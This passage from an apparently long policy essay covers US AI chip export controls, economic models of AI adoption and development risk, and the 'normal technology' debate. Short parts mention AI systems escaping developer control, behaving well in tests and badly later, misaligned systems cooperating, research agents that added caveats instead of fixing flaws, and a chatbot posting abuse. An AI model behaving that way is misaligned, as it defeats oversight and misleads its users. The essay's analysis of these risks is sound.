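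For the middle group, access to chips came with political conditions. According to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), governments could double their chip allocations by signing arrangements that aligned their policies on export controls, clean energy and technology security with those of the United States. Validated companies also had to remove advanced Chinese chips and networking equipment from their supply chains. A Gulf state that wanted a very large data centre would have had to choose between American and Chinese hardware, at least for the company that ran it.

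This leverage depended on the lack of a good alternative. According to Anthropic, Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 910C, delivered half as much computation per watt as Nvidia's GB200, and only about 20% of the earlier 910B chips came off the production line without defects. In early 2025, a country that refused the American terms would have struggled to buy enough chips elsewhere. But the terms gave such countries a reason to support other suppliers. Harithas expected them to drift away slowly rather than rebel, building middling AI technologies of their own that would be good enough for some independence from Washington. The leverage would have weakened as Chinese production improved, and using it may have contributed to that decline.

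This part of the Framework could have affected catastrophic risk only indirectly. Keeping large clusters out of unfriendly or poorly guarded places reduces the number of governments that could build dangerous systems and makes it easier for the remaining ones to agree on rules. It also leaves a few American companies, and the government that regulates them, in control of frontier AI. BIS did not discuss that concentration as a danger, though a country in the middle group might reasonably have seen it as one.

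### The responses

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) had received 67 comments on the Framework by mid-May 2025. Much of the argument was about how to win a technological race.

Anthropic strongly supported the Framework and wanted BIS to tighten it. The company expected "powerful AI", as capable as Nobel Prize winners in most fields, as soon as late 2026 or 2027, and thought the first country to build it would gain a decisive advantage. It argued that the controls would have more effect over time, since countries limited to older chips could face training costs ten times higher by 2027. It also cited Epoch AI's finding that since late 2021 training computation had grown about threefold a year at Chinese laboratories and fivefold at American ones. If both rates held for three years, the American lead in computation would grow by a factor of (5/3)^3, or about 4.6. In *Securing America's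 Compute Advantage*, Anthropic asked BIS to lower the small-order limit, which smugglers could exploit, and called for more enforcement funding.

Anthropic had an interest in the outcome, because the Framework would have held back its foreign competitors. Its comment also discussed misuse. In the company's own tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then its latest model, gave better advice than earlier models on important steps towards a biological weapon, although it still made critical errors. This is a reason to keep such models from dangerous people, but the comment's main proposals concerned China's chip supply, which has little to do with whether a terrorist can obtain a model.

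The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued in a submitted comment that the worldwide spread of American models helps developers improve their products, because they rely on data about how people use them and only a global market can supply enough of it. Cato cited DeepSeek, the Chinese laboratory whose models had come close to the best American ones that winter, as a sign that the American lead was far from assured. Anthropic drew the opposite lesson from DeepSeek, quoting its founder, Liang Wenfeng, as saying that the embargo on advanced chips was his main constraint and that Chinese laboratories might need up to four times as much computing power to match American results.

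Both readings can be true, since a laboratory can be held back and still be close behind. Cato's point about data is weaker than it looks, because the Framework left companies free to sell access to their models through an API, which is how they collect most of that data. The point is stronger as a warning about the future, because foreign customers who worry that the US government might cut them off have a reason to build their products on non-American models.

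Nvidia had attacked the rule on the day BIS announced it. Ned Finkle, its vice-president for government affairs, argued in a company statement that the rule would do nothing for American security and would weaken the country's competitiveness. Nvidia stood to lose sales and Anthropic stood to gain protection, but neither interest settles who was right. That depends on how soon foreign customers could get comparable chips elsewhere. If it would have taken them several years, the rule would have cost Nvidia some revenue and given the United States more time. If it would have taken only one or two, the United States might have lost both the customers and the leverage.

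On the same day, two members of the European Commission, the EU's executive, Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič, expressed concern about the limits on some member states and their companies. They argued that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States and not a security threat, so selling it chips without limits was in America's interest. Because goods move freely within the EU's single market, an American cap on chips for Poland but not Germany would have been hard to enforce. The middle group included both NATO allies and countries that BIS suspected of passing chips to China.

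The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that works on the risk of human extinction from AI, supported the Framework for different reasons. Its *Response to RFC on AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) backed the general approach as a way to improve national security and reduce catastrophic risk, and linked it to a possible coordinated pause on dangerous AI development. It also proposed changes to the allocations and to the definition of controlled models relative to open ones. It drew attention to improvements in algorithms, which make any fixed threshold less effective over time, to the growing importance of protecting weights, and to uses of computing power outside the main phase of training. A model can improve a great deal with further training after that phase, or with more computation while it answers.

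Export controls could help governments verify a pause in large training runs, which they cannot do without knowing where the chips are. The Framework would have provided much of that information for countries outside the top group through licences for big shipments, inventories twice a year, inspections, and tests of whether chips had moved. It would also have concentrated the largest clusters in fewer countries, so fewer governments would need to agree to a pause. But any worldwide pause would have to include China, and the Framework gave China no reason to cooperate and a strong reason to build its own chips where the US could not monitor them.

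A pause would also have to bind American developers, and the Framework placed almost no requirements on them at home. Under the rule, a US company could train a model of any size domestically and use it for its own research without a licence or a safety test. US export law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreign employee as an export, which might have limited who could work with the weights, but BIS exempted permanent staff of American and allied companies. The security conditions applied only to weights stored abroad. A company storing a frontier model's weights in Singapore had to meet standards for guards, dedicated machines and limits on outgoing data, while a company storing the same weights in California did not, even though they could be stolen there too.

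The Framework offered almost no direct protection against a loss of control that began inside an American laboratory. Its requirement to keep computing power in the United States would have placed more frontier development where BIS had set no safety conditions. That concentration could still have helped if the US government later regulated frontier development, because one set of national rules would then have covered most of the world's largest training runs.

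## 2024 and 2025: the case that gradual adoption is safer, and the replies

Officials wrote the 2025 Framework to limit who could build advanced AI, and they expected its use in healthcare, education and food production to do good. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology economists Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) had already built a mathematical model in which society should slow that use as well. In their model, most of the economy should delay adopting AI for a while so that society can watch for signs of disaster, because nobody yet knows how harmful AI will be and some uses will be hard to undo.

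This conclusion depends on the assumption that harm comes from using AI and not from building it. Other researchers share the assumption but expect adoption to be slow without any new rule. Their critics reply that the laboratories that build AI are its most dangerous users.

### A model of gradual adoption

Acemoglu and Lensman imagine an economy with many sectors, such as banking, farming and medicine. Each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, an event they call a disaster. For AI, their examples include disinformation that damages democracy, mass unemployment and cyberattacks that disrupt production. If a disaster strikes, every sector using the new technology suffers damage, and some of them cannot switch back. Schools, for instance, might be unable to get rid of chatbots even if they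 clearly harmed learning.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in their example |
|---|---|---|
| Q_O, Q_N | Quality of the old and new technology | Equal at the start |
| g_O, g_N | Yearly growth of each | 2%; 2.6% or 3.8% |
| α | How well N suits a sector | 1 |
| δ | Yearly damage in a sector after a disaster, as a multiple of Q_N | 1 to 5 |
| μ | Probability that a disaster is coming, if none has happened yet | 20% at the start |
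| λ | Yearly rate at which the disaster arrives, if one is coming | 5% |
| η | Chance that a sector using N cannot switch back | 50% |
| ρ | Discount rate, by which future output counts for less | 4% |

A planner who wants the most output, after subtracting damage, would switch a sector to N when

αQ_N − Q_O > μλη × [Q_O/(ρ − g_O) + (δ − α)Q_N/(ρ − g_N)].

The left side is the extra output the sector gains at that moment by using N. On the right, μλ is the yearly chance that a disaster strikes, and η is the chance that the sector then cannot switch back to O. The bracket is the resulting loss, which is all the future output O would have produced plus all the future damage in excess of N's output. Dividing a yearly amount by ρ − g gives its total over all future years when it grows at rate g and is discounted at rate ρ.

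Adoption is gradual because both sides of the condition change over time. N's advantage over O grows, so the gain from using N rises. Each year without a disaster also makes a disaster less likely. With the values in the table, μ falls from 20% to about 8% after 20 years and 3% after 40. Sectors with a low δ meet the condition first, and the most dangerous sectors meet it last. If N grows by 2.6% a year, the whole economy has adopted it after about 40 years.

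If N grows by 3.8% a year, full adoption takes almost 60 years. Faster growth, surprisingly, slows adoption because Acemoglu and Lensman assume that a more capable technology does more harm when people misuse it, which makes the trap worse. A loss that starts at one unit a year and grows along with N has a present value of 1/(0.04 − 0.026) ≈ 71 units at 2.6% growth and 1/(0.04 − 0.038) = 500 units at 3.8%. The benefits of N grow too, but most of them lie far in the future, so a delay of a few years gives up only a small share of them.

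Faster growth brings adoption forward in the safest sectors. By the same condition, they would start using N after about 9 years at the faster rate and 18 at the slower, because N becomes clearly better than O sooner. Acemoglu and Lensman find that faster growth calls for faster adoption where the damage from misuse would be smaller than the benefit (δ < α). The argument for holding back a fast-improving technology therefore applies only where the damage could exceed the benefit.

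The 40 and 60 years are not reliable forecasts. Acemoglu and Lensman set the starting probability at 20%, twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, to cover lesser disasters too. But they set the damage at one to five times a sector's output, which cannot represent human extinction, and they acknowledge that their formula may not suit that case. The model also breaks down if N grows faster than the discount rate, so it cannot describe the explosive growth that some AI forecasters expect.

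### An example with two periods

Suppose a group of hospitals can adopt an AI tool now or wait for one period. The tool is worth an extra $10 million per period. There is a 20% chance that it has a dangerous flaw. Any such flaw will be discovered at the start of the second period, whether or not the hospitals are using the tool. If they depend on the tool by then, there is a 50% chance that they cannot remove it and lose $150 million.

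If the hospitals adopt the tool now, their expected gain in millions of dollars is

10 + 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 0.5 × 150 = 3.

If they wait, they gain nothing in the first period and adopt the tool in the second only if it proves sound:

0.8 × 10 = 8.

By waiting, the hospitals give up $10 million of early benefits and avoid an expected loss of $15 million. If the tool improves quickly, so that both the benefit and the possible loss double in the second period, adopting now is worth −$4 million and waiting is worth $16 million. The advantage of waiting grows from $5 million to $20 million because the expected loss avoided doubles to $30 million, while the hospitals still give up only the first period's $10 million.

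| Case | Adopt now | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 3 | 8 |
| Benefit and loss double in the second period | −4 | 16 |
| Less dangerous use, with a loss of 50 | 13 | 8 |
| The flaw comes to light only through use | 3 | 0 |

In the last case, the hospitals learn nothing by waiting. In the second period they would face the same unknown flaw, with an expected benefit of 8 and an expected loss of 15, so they would never adopt the tool. They could do better with a trial in which a tenth of the hospitals adopted the tool now and the others waited for the result. The expected gain would be 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 8 = 7.5, almost as much as if they could learn about the flaw without a trial.

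Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns at the same speed however many sectors adopt the technology. They argue that people can recognise many misuses before a technology is widespread, but concede that early adoption might speed up learning and could justify experiments in a few sectors. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the economist Li Gan (2026) cites a 2025 paper by a different economist, Gans, which finds that learning from adoption generally favours faster adoption. So the case for delay is strongest where people can discover the danger without using the technology widely, for example by testing it in a laboratory.

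### Why firms adopt too fast

If the hospitals' owner bore only $50 million of the $150 million loss, and patients and insurers bore the rest, adopting now would be worth $13 million to the owner and waiting would be worth $8 million, so it would adopt now. Society as a whole would gain $3 million from adopting now and $8 million from waiting.

In the full model, each firm considers only the damage it would bear itself, γ, which is at most δ. It follows the planner's condition with γ in place of δ, so it switches too early whenever others would bear part of the harm. Firms may also switch in the wrong order. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of AI-generated disinformation, which might be disastrous for democracy but profitable for the social media platforms that carry it.

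A government could correct this with a tax on using N, set for each sector at

μλη(δ − γ)Q_N/(ρ − g_N),

which is the expected harm that the firm ignores. In one of their examples, the most dangerous sector has δ = 5 and γ ≈ 2.2. At the start, its tax would equal almost its entire output from N at the slower growth rate, and nearly seven times that output at the faster one. A tax that high is a ban in all but name. It would eventually fall towards zero if no disaster came, as long as people became reassured faster than the possible damage grew (λ > g_N).

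A single tax rate for every sector doesn't correct the order in which sectors adopt. A social media platform might do damage of 5 and bear 1 of it, while a warehouse company might do damage of 2 and bear all of it. A uniform tax would delay both, but the platform would still adopt first because it has less to lose. Acemoglu and Lensman show that the government could instead let low-damage sectors choose freely and bar the others from adopting until a set date. They call this a regulatory sandbox and compare it to the European Union's proposed AI Act, which put stricter rules on uses such as critical infrastructure and law enforcement. A sandbox requires a regulator who knows roughly where the damage would fall, and combining it with a tax works better than using either alone.

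### Danger during development

In this model, a disaster does no damage if no sector uses N. The quality of N also grows at the same rate whether or not anyone adopts it, so slower adoption neither slows the laboratories nor makes their work safer. These assumptions suit a chatbot that harms pupils' learning, but not an AI system that escapes its developer's control before release or a pathogen that a terrorist designs with a downloaded model, because neither of those harms requires a school or hospital to adopt anything.

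Suppose we add a harm δ₀Q_N that comes from building N. This harm is the same whether or not a given sector uses the technology, so it drops out of the adoption condition, and delaying adoption does not reduce it. If δ₀ accounts for most of the danger, a rule that slows adoption gives up benefits and leaves most of the danger in place.

We could also treat AI research as a sector, since developers use their models to write code and run experiments. If an accident there could harm everyone, while the company could lose no more than its own value, this sector has a very high δ and a much lower γ. By Acemoglu and Lensman's reasoning, it should then adopt AI last. But AI developers are among the first to use a new model, usually before its release.

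Gan, who works at Texas A&M University, published two models in November 2026 in which the danger comes from developing AI. In both, a laboratory divides its computing power among customers, safety research, and capability research, which produces stronger AI. The models cover the period from the first AI that fully automates software engineering to one that outperforms top human experts at virtually every intellectual task, which lasts 18 months at full speed. The catastrophe is an irreversible loss of human control. Its probability at full speed is 75%, a figure Gan takes from a forecasting group's worked example.

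Gan divides the danger into state risk and step risk. State risk builds up every month that a model of a given capability operates, because the model has more chances to act against its developers' intentions. Step risk comes with each increase in capability, because training a stronger model is dangerous however slowly the laboratory does it. Slowing research spreads the same steps over more months, which by itself would raise the total risk. Slowing helps because safety researchers learn more in the extra time, which makes every later month and step less dangerous.

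In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan asks who should give up computing power to make room for more safety research. At full speed, the laboratory uses 50% of its computing power for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% for customers. If customers give up services worth 11.5% of what they would have received over 18 months, and the laboratory does more of the extra safety work early, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%. If the probability starts at 25%, it falls to 14%.

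Here a limit on use reduces catastrophic risk only because the laboratory spends the freed computing power on safety. Gan's formula for risk does not depend on how many customers the laboratory has. If the laboratory moved the 45% of its computing power that had served customers to capability research instead, that research would go about 38% faster, because in the model its speed rises with the square root of its computing power (√(0.95/0.5) ≈ 1.38). A government that restricted domestic chatbot use without controlling what developers did with the spare chips could therefore increase the risk.

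Taking computing power away from serving customers is also not always the least harmful way to free it up. In 2026, at least 73% of one frontier laboratory's spending on computing went on things other than serving paying customers, according to its accounts. For a laboratory like that, Gan finds that customers lose less if the computing power comes from capability research.

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, asks whether a regulator can guarantee both a risk ceiling of about 1% a month and a delay of no more than 12 months. The limit on delay reflects the time a rival would need to catch up. Without safety research, the final model would be about 57 times as risky as the ceiling allows, so researchers would have to halve the risk almost six times. This would take 17.2 months even with all the laboratory's computing power, and the deadline leaves at most 30 months in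 total. The regulator can therefore guarantee both only if safety research is at least 57% as productive as Gan assumes, and nobody has measured how productive it is.

One policy can meet both promises: do only safety research at first, then follow the original development path. Computing power in the model quadruples each year, so a laboratory that starts a year late needs only an eighth of it for capability research instead of half, and can use the rest for safety research. In one version of this policy, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 8%. Customers lose 13% of the value of five years of services, including everything they would have received in the first two years.

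These percentages are based on judgements about a scenario, and both models represent the rival only as a fixed deadline. Gan's work also cannot settle whether the danger lies in development, because Gan assumes this in both models, just as Acemoglu and Lensman assume that it lies in use. The choice of assumption strongly affects which policies look reasonable. A two-year halt in services to customers would look extreme in a model of dangerous uses, because safe sectors would lose as much as dangerous ones, but it can make sense if the danger lies in development.

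### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, agree with Acemoglu and Lensman that the risks of AI come mainly from its use. But in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they expect adoption to take decades even if no government slows it down. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet. They stress in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that the word does not mean mundane or predictable.

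"AI as Normal Technology" distinguishes between inventing a method, building products from it and getting people to adopt those products. Each step has its own speed limit. A laboratory may improve its language model in months, but a hospital then needs a product that works with its records, evidence that the product is safe, and staff who have changed their routines. Factory owners gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after the first central power station opened, because they first had to redesign their buildings and reorganise work around it.

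Adoption is slowest where mistakes can do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier compiled about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour or outcomes, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most used decades-old statistical methods, partly because it is hard to foresee how a complex model will fail. For example, the health-records company Epic sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in Epic's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of the signs it used was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, by which point a warning is of little use to that doctor. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because companies could not let them learn from crashes on public roads.

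This seems to contradict Acemoglu and Lensman's finding that firms adopt too fast, but they can both be right about different industries. When a self-driving car hits someone, everybody knows whose car it was. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that Cruise fell behind its more careful rival Waymo after losing its licence. In Acemoglu and Lensman's terms, γ is close to δ for self-driving cars. It is much harder to trace a society's troubles to a platform's recommendation algorithm, so social media companies can ignore most of the harm they do. Narayanan and Kapoor use the same contrast to argue for sector-by-sector regulation.

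They apply similar reasoning to loss of control. In their view, a very capable AI system becomes dangerous only when people give it power, and organisations will not let a system make important decisions until it has proved reliable in smaller ones. For example, an organisation would not give more responsibility to a robot that robbed a shop because someone had asked it to get paperclips quickly. They regard an AI system that behaves well during tests and badly later as an engineering problem, which developers can work on by using other AI systems and examining the model's internal workings.

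This argument works well for a bank deciding whether to let AI approve loans, but less well for a developer's own research, where a system may get wide permissions before anyone outside the company has tested it. The argument also assumes that good behaviour in small matters predicts good behaviour in large ones, which is doubtful if a system can tell the two apart.

### Resilience instead of restriction

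Narayanan and Kapoor oppose most limits on who can obtain AI, such as export controls, licences to build or distribute powerful models, and bans on open-weight models. They call this approach nonproliferation. The knowledge needed to build a capable model is already widespread and training keeps getting cheaper, so they expect governments to need ever harsher measures to enforce such limits. If the limits did hold, many products would depend on a few companies' models, and one flaw could affect them all. They give the example of the computer worms that spread in the 2000s because so many people used Windows.

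They also doubt that developers can build a model that nobody can misuse. A criminal planning to steal passwords may ask a model only to write a persuasive email, and the request gives the model no way to distinguish fraud from marketing. Spam filters, browser warnings and staff training can stop the attack whether a person or a model wrote the message.

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, which means preparing society to withstand harm and recover from it. They think that most resilience measures, such as early-warning systems, protection for whistleblowers, and technical expertise in government, would help even if their view of AI's future is wrong. They also favour releasing open models, so that defenders everywhere have good tools and no company becomes too powerful. They admit that open release would make a superintelligent AI harder to contain if anyone built one. Much of the dispute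 over restriction is about how likely it is that anyone will.

In May 2026 they replied to the journalist Derek Thompson in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. Thompson's *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) had described their view that AI is a successor to electricity, the car and the internet. By their account, Thompson accepted that AI would change the economy slowly but thought that its use in cyberattacks and biological weapons could justify barring companies from selling dangerous models.

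In their reply, Kapoor and Narayanan clarified that an attacker can do harm without going through the slow process by which organisations adopt a technology. Slow adoption therefore offers no protection against misuse. The risk of misuse depends on whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. Limits on adoption would not reduce that risk either, and might leave defenders without good tools.

They also estimated that restricting access could delay dangerous capabilities by a few months at most, because open-weight models and rival states follow the leaders so closely. A delay that short helps only people who are ready to use it. They did not oppose all restrictions. They thought that export controls on chips were a modest intervention and that testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare.

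Kapoor and Narayanan base their cybersecurity proposals on the response to earlier tools that found software flaws far faster than any human could. Governments left these tools freely available, and defenders, who had better access to their own systems than attackers did, used them to test and repair those systems. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the early internet had a painful period when teenagers could bring down major websites. They want governments to pay for similar testing at schools, hospitals and power grids, which cannot afford it themselves. For biological weapons, they propose closer screening of orders for synthetic DNA, tracking of dangerous materials, and exercises in which trusted experts try to get past these controls.

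Governments have done little to build resilience, and Kapoor and Narayanan offer a plausible reason. Resilience requires legislatures, agencies, hospitals and companies to spend money and work together, while a president acting alone can restrict a handful of AI companies. Restrictions also burden the companies that create the risk, which many people find satisfying.

Resilience and restriction depend on each other more than this dispute suggests. A hospital can install a security update in weeks, so delaying the spread of advanced AI by a few months could prevent many attacks. Laboratories for detecting pathogens might take years to build, so the same delay would help little unless the government had started early. Resilience is also a poor answer to existential risk, because a society can recover from a disaster only if it survives and keeps control of its own affairs.

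### The AI Futures Project's reply

The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, had published a scenario called *AI 2027* in which AI systems take over AI research and soon surpass humans. It is also the source of Gan's 75% figure. Members of the group answered Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). They expected AI to begin improving itself within two to ten years, which would make most observations about current AI irrelevant. They also disputed that adoption was slow.

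Members of the AI Futures Project argued that Narayanan and Kapoor had studied the most cautious users, while the boldest ones determine how fast AI spreads. Hospitals may take years to approve a sepsis tool, but a doctor can open ChatGPT in a browser without approval. The AI Futures Project cited a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. In a survey of government employees, 51% used AI at least several times a week. The project's members also noted that leading chatbots suggested a formula much like the one behind President Trump's 2025 tariffs, although the government denied having used AI.

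Some of this adoption was careless. Shortly before the reply appeared, an update led Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, to call itself "MechaHitler" and post violent abuse for hours. Its owners briefly took it offline, and millions of people went on asking it factual questions after it returned. A study had also found that AI made programmers slower. The AI Futures Project remarked that if people adopt a harmful tool this fast, they will adopt a useful one even faster. This resembles Acemoglu and Lensman's point about firms, though these users may be misjudging even their own interests.

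These surveys count anyone who uses AI, however little. Narayanan and Kapoor had already noted that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours. A doctor who asks a chatbot to check a treatment plan still makes the decision. So both sides could be right about adoption in 2025, since many people had started using AI but few institutions had reorganised around it. The AI Futures Project replied that a few minutes of use can matter a great deal if the user is setting national policy.

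Its stronger argument was that only the AI laboratories, the government and the military need to adopt AI for it to become dangerous. Laboratories face little regulation, know the technology better than anyone, and can use a new model as soon as they have trained it. If AI speeds up their research, capabilities can advance quickly while schools and factories are still experimenting with chatbots, so slow adoption in the wider economy gives no protection against this.

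The AI Futures Project also criticised resilience, arguing that AI can protect people from other AI only if the protecting systems are trustworthy, and that two misaligned systems might cooperate. Its members doubted that governments could respond to a crisis more easily if many actors had powerful AI. They asked whether it would be easier to cut off terrorists' money in a world with a few large banks or one with thousands of cryptocurrencies. The comparison is fair for emergencies in which a government must stop something, but less so when one dominant model has a flaw, because alternatives would help.

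The two groups agreed on more than the titles of their publications suggest. According to dkalish's *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, Kapoor and *AI 2027* co-author Eli Lifland held a public debate in May 2025 in which both wanted developers to disclose more about their models' capabilities and governments to prepare for shocks such as job losses. The AI Futures Project described Narayanan and Kapoor as perhaps 75% allies.

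### The evidence of 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast for the economy held up well in the first year. In their May 2026 essay, they cite Thompson's observations that growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment was rising even in some jobs that had seemed vulnerable to AI. In *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, published in How to Think About Technology in November 2026, the historian of technology Lee Vinsel called the adoption of generative AI so ordinary as to be boring. But both sides would expect slow economic change before AI takes over AI research, so it is weak evidence about which of them is right about the danger.

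AI research offers a better test. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that by November 2026, AI agents at OpenAI were completing 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Some researchers were spending $23,000 a day on coding agents. The agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex programming tasks on the software that runs finished models. This fits the AI Futures Project's claim that laboratories adopt AI quickly and use it for the work that matters most to AI progress.

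Whole research projects were harder for AI agents. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, published in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology in August 2026, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues described giving leading agents the main questions from two unpublished AI papers, with six days and thousands of dollars to spend on each. The researchers who had written those papers reviewed the results and rejected both.

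The agents had proposed some ideas that impressed the reviewers, but abandoned them after trying them on poor or artificial data. They stopped with more than half of their budget for AI models unspent. When their own automated reviews identified weaknesses, they added caveats instead of changing their approach. Two projects are a small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own way of doing the research. Still, the reasons for rejection are specific and concern judgement more than technical skill.

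In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026), at the research group Epoch AI, avoided some of these problems by measuring results. They asked agents to invent a training method as good as one that humans had recently published and the agents had never seen. The agents' best attempts achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, after experiments that used thousands of dollars of computing time.

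As of autumn 2026, agents could speed up much of the work in a laboratory but could not run the research themselves. Narayanan expected automation to increase gradually. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a conference speech from July, Narayanan (2026) defended the idea of AI as a normal technology "unless and until" something like self-improving AI changes how it affects the world. The AI Futures Project had answered the point about gradual change a year earlier, noting that a steep exponential curve is gradual too. Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues also acknowledge that many evaluations over the previous year found that agents can now make progress on research tasks whose results are easy to check, so the failures on whole projects in August and October may not predict how agents will perform in 2027.

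## May 2025 to December 2026: the Framework's withdrawal, its successors and how capabilities spread anyway

On 13 May 2025, two days before exporters had to comply with the 2025 Framework, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it in the meantime. The government then took 18 months to repeal the text and issue a successor. During that time, Chinese developers could rent advanced chips that they could not legally buy, in countries such as Malaysia.

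### Eighteen months without a replacement

BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) justifies the decision by arguing that the Framework would have stifled innovation, burdened companies and harmed relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. Jeffery Kessler, the under secretary responsible for export controls, promised to share American AI with trusted countries while keeping it from adversaries. Alongside the announcement, BIS issued guidance on chip smuggling and the risks of using Huawei's Ascend chips, but nothing to replace the Framework's control on model weights.

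The Framework stayed on the books because an agency cannot repeal a regulation with a press release. Kevin Wolf, a lawyer who once ran US export controls, said in Tom's Hardware's *America’s AI chip rules keep changing* that the administration was not enforcing it. He said existing trade carried on much as before, but nobody could tell whether a data centre planned for a given country would still be legal in a year. Some firms held back investment, while others hurried to make money before the rules changed again. Older controls became uncertain too. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* reports that on 31 May 2026 BIS had to confirm that exporters still needed a licence to supply Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries.

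The Commerce Department sent a draft replacement for the Framework to other agencies in late February 2026 and withdrew it on 13 March without giving a reason. The draft would have required US approval for chip exports to anywhere in the world, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026). Freifeld (2026) reported for Reuters that it might also have required foreign governments to invest in American data centres or give security guarantees before receiving 200,000 chips or more. The department had just called Biden's version "burdensome, overreaching, and disastrous", but people who knew the draft thought it was also quite burdensome. A former official told Freifeld that the withdrawal probably reflected disagreement within the administration.

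Meanwhile, the government had relaxed its controls on China. A January rule (Federal Register, 2026) set conditions for licensing some chip sales there, including a cap of 50% of the volume of the same product sold for use in the United States. If Nvidia sold a million of one chip to American customers, it could apply to send up to 500,000 to China, ten times what the Framework would have allocated to Poland or India for three years. The best chip on offer was Nvidia's H200, which has the same processing score as the H100. According to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, Nvidia had stopped selling the H200 to China by November.

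Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, called the policy contradictory. He said the Framework's main goal was to put as much of the world's AI computing power as possible in data centres that the United States trusts. For a year and a half, the government instead allowed chip exports to most countries with little idea of where the chips ended up, and officials cannot easily reconstruct the record of shipments that the Framework's licences would have produced.

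### The rule on rented chips

An export control usually applies when a chip crosses a border or changes hands. A Chinese company that rents time on a chip in Malaysia never receives the chip, only the results of its calculations. The 2023 controls on deliveries to Chinese companies abroad did not specify whether they covered rented computing power. As a result, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand were regularly among the ten largest importers of AI chips, though their economies rank far lower.

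BIS addressed this gap with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains how a licence requirement arises. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if it knows that the centre gives, or will give, Chinese companies access to more than 12 million TPP, the measure of processing performance that the Framework also used. The same limit covers companies from the other embargoed countries and Macau, and companies whose ultimate parent is based there. For the H100, it comes to

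12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips.

Newer chips are faster, so 223 of Nvidia's B300s are enough to exceed the limit. BIS adds up the computing power that all such customers use at one data centre, or across several that share their workloads, so an operator cannot stay under the limit by splitting a cluster between two buildings.

Suppliers cannot avoid the rule by not asking questions. "Knowledge" includes awareness that a forbidden use is highly probable, and a supplier must collect the data centre's own checks on who its customers are and who owns them. If the centre refuses to provide them, BIS presumes that the supplier knew about the forbidden use. The rule still applies after delivery. If a Malaysian firm bought 5,000 H100s to serve local banks and in 2027 wanted to rent 1,000 of them to a company in Beijing, BIS would treat the change of use as a new transfer, and the Malaysian firm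 itself would need a licence. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that the requirement extends to renting chips to train models for Chinese companies, which makes front companies harder to use.

Officials decide each application on its merits, without the presumption of denial that applied to most chip shipments to China in 2022. Operators that already provided this much computing power have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence. The rule exempts systems that only rank or recommend products and content, such as those of online shops. It also excludes data centres inside the United States, because their chips were not exported. A Chinese developer could therefore still rent 10,000 H100s in Texas without a licence under this rule, although American authorities would find it easier to intervene there.

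BIS also reinterpreted its 2023 control to mean that exporters have needed a licence since then for any foreign data centre where a Chinese company uses more than half of the computing power. Under that test, a Chinese customer could rent 49,000 of the H100s in a centre with 100,000 without triggering the requirement, while the new test begins at 758.

The rule's legal basis is uncertain. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS used to advise that export law did not cover the sale of computing power, because the seller ships nothing to the user. BIS had also supported a bill to give itself that authority. *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) reports that the bill passed the House of Representatives but has not become law. Unusually, BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National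 Security Council had directed and written the rule. WilmerHale reads this as a sign of a split within the government.

The same document finally repealed most of the Framework. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) lists the three groups of countries, the scheme for trusted data centres and the control on model weights among the parts removed. Because of the risk of smuggling, chip exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence unless the recipient is an American company. In effect, the government stopped rationing computing power worldwide and returned to denying it to China. It also dropped the security conditions for frontier models stored abroad.

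### The bills in Congress

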